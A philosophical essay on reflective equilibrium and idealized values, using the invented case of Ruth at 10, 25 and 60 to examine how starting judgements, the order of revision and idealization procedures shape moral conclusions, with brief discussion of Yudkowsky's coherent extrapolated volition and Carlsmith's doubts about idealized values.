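A person using the method first gathers her judgements, some about particular cases and some more general. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgements and that she could apply to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them, and she continues until her principles and judgements all fit together.

At 25, for example, Ruth thinks that a friend was right to turn down a job the friend's father had arranged, and that her cousin was wrong to leave his small children for a year to go sailing. She tries out the principle that people should run their own lives. It explains her view of the friend but implies that the cousin did nothing wrong. She could stop blaming him, but she would rather amend the principle, so that people should run their own lives unless somebody depends on them. Then she remembers that her mother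 is getting old, and has to decide whether the exception applies to her too.

If Ruth stopped after a little tidying like this, she would have reached what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. He wanted a wide one, for which a person also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added background theories, such as Ruth's beliefs about psychology or economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls doubted anyone could finish this process, but thought people could get closer by comparing a few serious alternatives.

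Daniels also required the background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose Ruth at 60 defends the feasts by saying that families without shared customs fall apart. This supports her view if she believes it because she has watched it happen, but not if she believes it only because she loves the feasts, since she is then repeating the same judgement.

A person's starting judgements decide much of the result in a narrow equilibrium, which is a tidier version of what she already thought. In a wide one, she may end up rejecting most of them. Michael DePaul even allows for a moral conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to see everything differently. Catherine Elgin applies a modest presumption in favour of a person's initial judgements, because otherwise the person could make her views coherent by ignoring whatever didn't fit. In this debate, "initial" judgements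 are the ones a person holds when she starts to reflect, which needn't be the ones she held first in life. If Ruth began reflecting at 60, Elgin's presumption would therefore favour tradition.

### What Rawls filters out

Rawls admitted only "considered" judgements, those made when a person is least likely to go wrong. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) lists his conditions. The person must want to get the answer right, be calm and clear-headed, and have nothing to gain or lose from it. She must also be confident of her answer, or have held it for some time.

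Ruth can meet these conditions at any age. If someone had asked her at ten about a girl in a story who defied her father, she would have answered calmly and confidently, with nothing at stake. Rawls's filter removes judgements that people make in a temper or for a bribe, but Ruth can't use it to choose which period of her life to draw on.

Two of Rawls's conditions do little to settle whether to start from Ruth's values at 25 or at 60. In early work, he required a competent moral judge, meaning any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education. That would exclude only Ruth at ten, and he no longer states it explicitly in *A Theory of Justice*. The other condition is that she hold to her judgement, and its result depends on how long she must do so. If a month is enough, all three value sets pass. If she must hold it for fifty years, both independence and tradition fail, leaving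 only the few things she has always believed.

The condition about having nothing to gain could exclude too many judgements. Ruth benefits at 25 if women may live where they like, and at 60 if grown children come home. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that, read strictly, the condition would stop a person of colour from relying on her judgement that people of colour deserve equal consideration. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find that reading uncharitable, since the person could ask whether she would still hold the judgement if it didn't affect her. But they agree that there is a problem, and would rather admit even a raw judgement like "I am being treated unfairly here" and test it during reflection.

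### One rule and three starts

A simplified version of the method makes it easier to see how much the starting point matters. Suppose Ruth follows only one rule: when two of her judgements conflict, she drops the one she holds less firmly. The invented numbers below show how firmly she holds four judgements at each age, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Judgement | At 10 | At 25 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
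| Nobody should take the punishment for what someone else did | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| A family should keep its troubles to itself | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A grown woman should decide for herself where she lives | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| A daughter should move home when her parents ask | 9 | 4 | 8 |

Ruth considers two cases at each age. In the first, a young man has stolen money from a shop, and the owner is about to sack an errand boy for it. The thief's sister knows the truth, but her family wants her to keep quiet. In the second, a woman has a flat and a job in a distant city, and her mother, who is lonely but in good health, asks her to move back.

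| Case | Starting at 10 | Starting at 25 | Starting at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errand boy | Speak up (9 against 8) | Speak up (9 against 3) | Speak up (10 against 7) |
| The mother's request | Move home (9 against 2) | Stay (9 against 4) | Move home (8 against 6) |

Ruth reaches the same conclusion about the errand boy whether she starts from her values at 10, 25 or 60, although she cares about family privacy far more at 10 and 60 than at 25. Her conclusions about the mother's request differ. She applies the same rule correctly to the same case each time, so the difference comes entirely from the values she starts from.

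Small changes would undo some of the agreement. At ten she favors speaking up by only one point, and a slightly more secretive upbringing would have reversed her answer. Her answers at ten and 60 also agree about the mother's request, but probably for different reasons. At ten she thinks that daughters should do as their parents say, while at 60 she thinks that families should stay close. If a father forbade his daughter to visit her grandmother, the first reason would support obeying him and the second would support visiting.

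Real reflection is less mechanical than this. Another encyclopedia entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that a person who finds a conflict among her beliefs needn't favour any type of belief. She decides by what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection, and an argument can change how firmly she believes something.

Suppose Ruth reflects more widely and talks to women who moved home for parents who were lonely but well. Most of them say that both sides ended up unhappier. If this lowers the last judgement in the table by three points at every age, its scores become 6 at ten, 1 at 25 and 5 at 60. At ten she still favours moving home, by 6 to 2, and at 25 she still favours staying. At 60 she switches to staying, by 6 to 5, so the starts at 25 and 60 now lead to the same answer, while the start at ten still leads to a different one.

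Even this assumes that the women's reports would carry the same weight at each age. A girl who thinks daughters should obey might conclude that these women were unhappy because they went home grudgingly. The judgements a person starts from then affect which arguments she finds convincing, as well as which judgements she has to revise.

Rawls's demand for confidence has a weakness. Suppose Ruth, with the same numbers, discards every judgement below 5 before she begins. She would lose the judgement that a woman should decide where she lives at ten, and the one about moving home at 25. She would see no conflict in the mother's request at either age, and no later argument could strengthen the judgement she had discarded. The Stanford entry gives a harsher example, of someone with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality but has little confidence in it. Reflection might have built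 on that faint judgement, but the filter would remove it.

Ruth can't begin from all three value sets at once without relying on the judgements she has at 60. If she averaged the columns, moving home would score 7 and deciding for herself about 5.7. But she can only remember the confidence she had at 25, not feel it, and she has to decide now how seriously to take it. Giving the ten-year-old an equal share would also be a decision about how to weight her selves, and it would need a defence.

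### How the order of revision matters

Two people with the same starting set can still end up in different places. Suppose that Ruth at 60 holds three judgements about the feasts:

- A nurse shouldn't leave his patients to go to a party (8).
- Everyone in the family should be at every feast (7).
- Grown children should decide for themselves how to spend their holidays (6).

Ruth's middle judgement, about attending the feast, conflicts with each of the other two, but those are compatible with each other. One year her daughter wants to go skiing instead of attending. By Ruth's rule, the feast outranks the children's freedom, so she drops the judgement about freedom. The next year her son, a nurse, has to work on the ward. The patients outrank the feast, so she drops the judgement about attendance and is left with only the one about nurses.

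If her son's shift had come first, Ruth would have dropped the judgement about attendance immediately. Her daughter's skiing would then have raised no conflict, and Ruth would still believe that her children may decide for themselves. In the first sequence, she gave up that belief to keep the judgement about attendance, which she later dropped too.

She can fix this by starting with her firmest judgement and adding the others in order of firmness, leaving out any that conflict with those she has already accepted. She then keeps her judgements about the patients and her children's freedom and rejects compulsory attendance, whatever order the cases came in. This works as long as no two conflicting judgements are equally firm and none becomes firmer or weaker along the way.

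But judgements often do change along the way. In an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order and wording in which they read them. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium answer that a person can learn about such effects and allow for them. Ruth could, for example, go through a list of cases again in reverse order. But she can't do that with her life, and decades of living alone followed by decades of family dinners may well have left her with different judgements than the opposite order would have.

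Rawls conceded that the starting judgements and the course of reflection might both affect where a person ends up. David Copp complains that this makes equilibrium an unstable standard, because a person can change what she is justified in believing by changing her mind, even when all the relevant facts stay the same. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should look for the step where they diverged and ask whether either of them chose badly there. He adds that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that she is justified in her conclusion.

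Ruth at 60 could try this with a diary she kept at 25. She might find a mistake, such as a belief that her mother never wanted her company. But if she finds only that she cared about independence at 9 then and at 6 now, she still won't know which number is better. Scanlon would say that if neither equilibrium contains a worse choice, both may be justified, and that judging them equally justified is as objective as judging one better than the other. That may be right, but Ruth would still have to choose whether to move home, as her mother has asked.

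### Whether a bad start can be corrected

A more serious worry is that the judgements a person begins with may be badly mistaken, and that fitting them together won't improve them. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs people hold most firmly are the most credible. A set of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and still be false.

In 2005, Peter Singer used two cases to question whether moral theory should rest on intuitive reactions. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues, cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than cases like diverting the trolley. Singer suggests that people evolved to recoil from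 killing at close quarters because humans have always been able to kill that way, while trolleys have existed for only a century or two. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has existed, and concludes that moral theory shouldn't rest on such reactions.

Kelly and McGrath (2010) imagine a man who believes that people are morally required to kill someone at random now and then. He is calm, confident and sincere, so his belief meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. They argue that he could reach equilibrium by adjusting his other beliefs to fit this one. By contrast, someone who began with baseless assumptions about fruit flies and used the best scientific methods would have to give those assumptions up. They conclude that some judgements must be reasonable before reflection begins. If so, the reasonableness of the result depends much more on whatever makes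 those judgements reasonable than on the search for equilibrium.

Under Ruth's crude rule, they are right about this man. The rule only removes the weaker of two conflicting judgements, so it can never remove the judgement he holds most firmly. If he holds that judgement at 10 and everything else at 8 or below, he will give up the rest of morality piece by piece.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that a wide equilibrium is much harder to reach than that. The man needs principles that cover a wide range of cases, have support from background theories and are at least as plausible overall as the alternatives. He can't dismiss objections one by one just because he doesn't feel like accepting them. In effect, several judgements count together. If his judgement in favour of random killing has a strength of 10 but conflicts with four others at 8, 7, 7 and 6, he would have to give up 28 points of belief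 to keep it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also doubt that anyone could construct an argument for random killing with credible premises.

They admit that they can't prove people would always give up such a judgement on reflection. If it survived, they say, we could explain why it had only seemed absurd, as with some strange principles of physics. It would then be reasonable for that man to accept it, though other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on theirs. This is a large concession. The reply works for a man who has one monstrous belief among ordinary ones, because the ordinary ones outweigh it. But if his other beliefs are just as cruel, they can't correct it, and more reflection could make him more consistently cruel.

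Coherentists, who think that beliefs gain support from how well they fit together, answer that a person can only begin from judgements he already holds. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgement in some way. Someone who wanted to remove bad judgements beforehand would need further judgements to choose a test for badness. Singer, for example, dismisses people's reactions to the footbridge case by relying on his own judgement that how long a way of killing has existed doesn't matter morally. That judgement is very plausible, but a defender of wide equilibrium can accept it too and revise the reactions accordingly.

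Singer complains that a method which absorbs every criticism in this way is close to empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method does rule out treating any class of moral judgements as safe, or worthless, before comparing it with the rest. So Ruth couldn't decide at the outset that everything she believed at ten was childish, or that everything she believes at 60 is wise.

The coherentist reply is right about where reflection starts, but it doesn't make the starting judgements reliable. Having no alternative to them isn't evidence that they are reliable. The reply justifies Ruth in starting from what she thinks now, and gives her a reason to look for people and arguments that might show she is wrong.

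### When morality itself is changing

The views of the people around Ruth change during her life too. Van der Burg (2003), in *Dynamic Ethics*, points out that many people then in their sixties had changed their views on sex and marriage a great deal since their youth. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the product of reflection, a set of principles that is supposed to last, and too little to the process. People must act before reflection is complete, so they need provisional conclusions, which they should expect to reopen.

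On his account, moral change mostly comes from concrete cases and broad ideals, while the rules and principles between them sum up past experience and tend to stay the same. Concrete cases unsettle these rules and principles, and ideals such as autonomy or good citizenship help people work out what to replace them with. The first steps rarely show where the change will lead. In the 1960s, a few people in the Dutch churches cautiously asked for a little more sympathy towards homosexuals, and they certainly weren't imagining same-sex marriage.

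Van der Burg therefore warns against insisting too strictly on coherence. A new moral insight often starts as a doubt that nobody can yet state clearly and fits badly with everything else, as with the idea that animals have a value of their own. Suppose that at 25 Ruth misses her first feast and feels a small pang of guilt, which she would rate at 2. By her crude rule, and by Rawls's demand for confidence, she should discard it. Van der Burg would have her keep it and see what comes of it, even though her views would be less coherent in the meantime. The pang could be the beginning of an insight or a leftover from her upbringing, and at 25 she can't tell which.

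He also doubts that anyone can do this alone, because a person who grew up in the past can hardly do justice to experiences she has never had, so he recommends critical discussion with people from very different backgrounds. Discussion can also correct mistakes about what others think. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm that most of them privately dislike because each believes the others approve of it. In surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for instance, few people supported female genital cutting, although it was widespread. At ten, Ruth may say that a good daughter obeys partly because she assumes everyone thinks so. She might have started from a different judgement if her aunts had been more open about what they thought.

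Van der Burg is less convincing about how to assess the changes. He says that people in the middle of a moral change can't tell whether it is progress, decline or a neutral adaptation, because they have no fixed point outside it to judge it from. Yet he is certain that growing from childhood to maturity is progress, and that Western views on how to treat women, homosexuals and people of colour have improved over the past century and a half. Most readers will agree, but they will be judging by values they hold after the change.

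His view of childhood may still give Ruth a reason to start from her values at 25 rather than those at ten, since she knew more by then. It is much harder to say that she was immature at 25 and had grown up by 60.

### Idealised values

We might ask what Ruth would value if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through, instead of choosing between her actual values at different ages. The values she would then hold are her idealised values. If she would reach the same ones from any age, it wouldn't matter which age she started from.

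Peter Railton gives an account of this kind in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. This may differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, since he isn't in Lonnie's position. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and for Railton this shows what is good for Lonnie.

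David Lewis's version, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), relies on imagination more than information. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, so a person who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we could. Lewis leaves open whether everyone would respond the same way. If people's dispositions differ enough, what counts as a value may also differ from person to person.

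Railton would ask what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. Lewis would ask her to imagine the flat and the feasts as vividly as she can and notice which of them she wants to want. Both methods would correct simple mistakes, such as thinking that her cousins never liked her. The difficulties begin when the idealised Ruth has to know what whole ways of life are like.

In 1994, David Sobel raised a problem for the idea that a person could compare lives by experiencing each one. Many lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them has never known anything else. His example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who has lived in a city can't find out what her life feels like to her, because they would bring their memories of the city with them. Perhaps they could live each life, forget it before starting the next, and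 recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubts that a person who suddenly remembered dozens of lives would be in a good state to compare them.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idealised person may also be too different to speak for the real one. To take in so much information, she would need abilities and sensitivities that the real person lacks, and acquiring them would change her character. What people notice also depends on what they are already like, so there may be no neutral point of view from which one person could appreciate everything. Ruth could fairly ask why she should obey someone who began as her but has become a stranger after living a hundred lives.

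A defender can reply that people often defer to someone better informed without sharing that person's character, as Lonnie might defer to a doctor. That is true when the two have the same aim, as Lonnie and the doctor do in wanting him to feel better. But if the idealised Ruth no longer cares about running her own life, the actual Ruth at 25 needs to know whether knowledge changed her mind or idealisation simply wore that concern away.

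### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what a very powerful AI should aim at, and didn't want its builders to permanently fix their own present values in it. Roughly, the system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and be cautious where they didn't.

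The condition "more the people they wished to be" gives weight to what people now think of their own values. A man who is ashamed of his contempt for foreigners would go into the calculation with less of it. If he is proud of it, this condition would not reduce it, and the system would have to rely on knowledge and other people's company to change him.

The proposal still has a starting point, which is the people alive when somebody runs it, as they are at that time. Ruth would therefore enter at 25 or at 60, depending on the date. Her age might not matter, but only if the extrapolation reaches the same result from both ages. The designers would also have to decide how much learning to simulate, in what order and with whom. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to govern how the extrapolation works, but those wishes also change between 25 and 60.

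### Many ways to idealise

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this difficulty is general. He discusses the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He had long regarded this view as roughly his best guess, but it has trouble with what he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Ruth could imagine an idealised version of herself who has every relevant fact and spends a year thinking alone, at her family's table, or in argument with the cleverest critics of both ways of life. These procedures may well give different results, and then "what Ruth would value on reflection" doesn't refer to anything definite. To choose between them, she has to rely on values she already holds. At 25 she would probably choose to think alone because she distrusts family pressure, but at 60 she might think that nobody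 understands a custom from outside it and choose her family's table.

Idealising herself before choosing a procedure would itself require a procedure, and whichever one she used might lead her to favour it. A year alone might make her surer that people think best alone, whereas a year with her family might make her value thinking with others.

A person who treats her idealised values as already settled is too passive, because she can only try to discover them and comply. Carlsmith thinks nobody can go on like that for ever. She can be mistaken about how to get what she already values, and she can choose how much authority to give to the results of different processes, but at some point she has to create the person she will be. In *On the limits of idealized values*, she can still consult several imagined better selves and take responsibility for what she makes of their advice.

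This seems right about the feasts but too pessimistic about the milk. Any procedure that a sensible person would accept gives Lonnie the facts about dehydration, so his choice of procedure makes no difference. Idealising works well where all the reasonable procedures agree. Carlsmith allows for this. His doubts are strongest without certain strong empirical assumptions, and one such assumption would be that people's values converge when they reflect. Nobody has put a person through anything close to ideal reflection once, let alone from several starting points, so we don't know how often values converge.

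### What agreement between the starts would show

When Ruth reaches the same answer about the errand boy at 10, 25 and 60, how strongly the agreement supports that answer depends on how reliable her starting points are and how independent they are of one another.

Suppose that there is a correct answer to a yes-or-no moral question, that both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and that Ruth has a 70 per cent chance of getting it right from each age. If her errors at the three ages are independent, then

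- the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343
- the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

and when all three agree, they are right with a probability of 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 per cent. If all three answers come from a single source, such as something her mother told her when she was five, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 70 per cent. If each start had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, agreement would count against the answer, which would then be right only about 23 per cent of the time.

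Ruth's three starts are not independent. They share a family, a language and a century, and the later ones grew out of the earlier ones. They also share whatever natural selection gave people, which worries Singer and Street. She would learn more if people with very different upbringings reached the same answer, particularly if they had expected a different one. Even that would not be proof, because they might share a human bias that none of them can see.

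If there are no moral truths apart from what people value, agreement can't be evidence of one, but it is still useful to Ruth. She can tell the shopkeeper the truth without first deciding which age's values to trust, since her values at each age support doing so. A constructivist could add that this judgement holds up when she tests it against everything she has ever cared about, which on his view is enough to make it correct for her.

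Disagreement between starting points doesn't show that a question has no right answer. One starting point may be worse informed, and the women who had moved home gave Ruth at 60 a reason to change her mind. More reflection might also help when a few conversations haven't produced agreement. But suppose that Ruth at 25 and Ruth at 60 knew the same facts, had considered the same arguments in every order, and still gave the mother different answers. More reflection of the same sort would be unlikely to bring them together, and whoever told the daughter what to do would be relying on one of Ruth's sets of values, or on some standard that reflection hadn't supplied.
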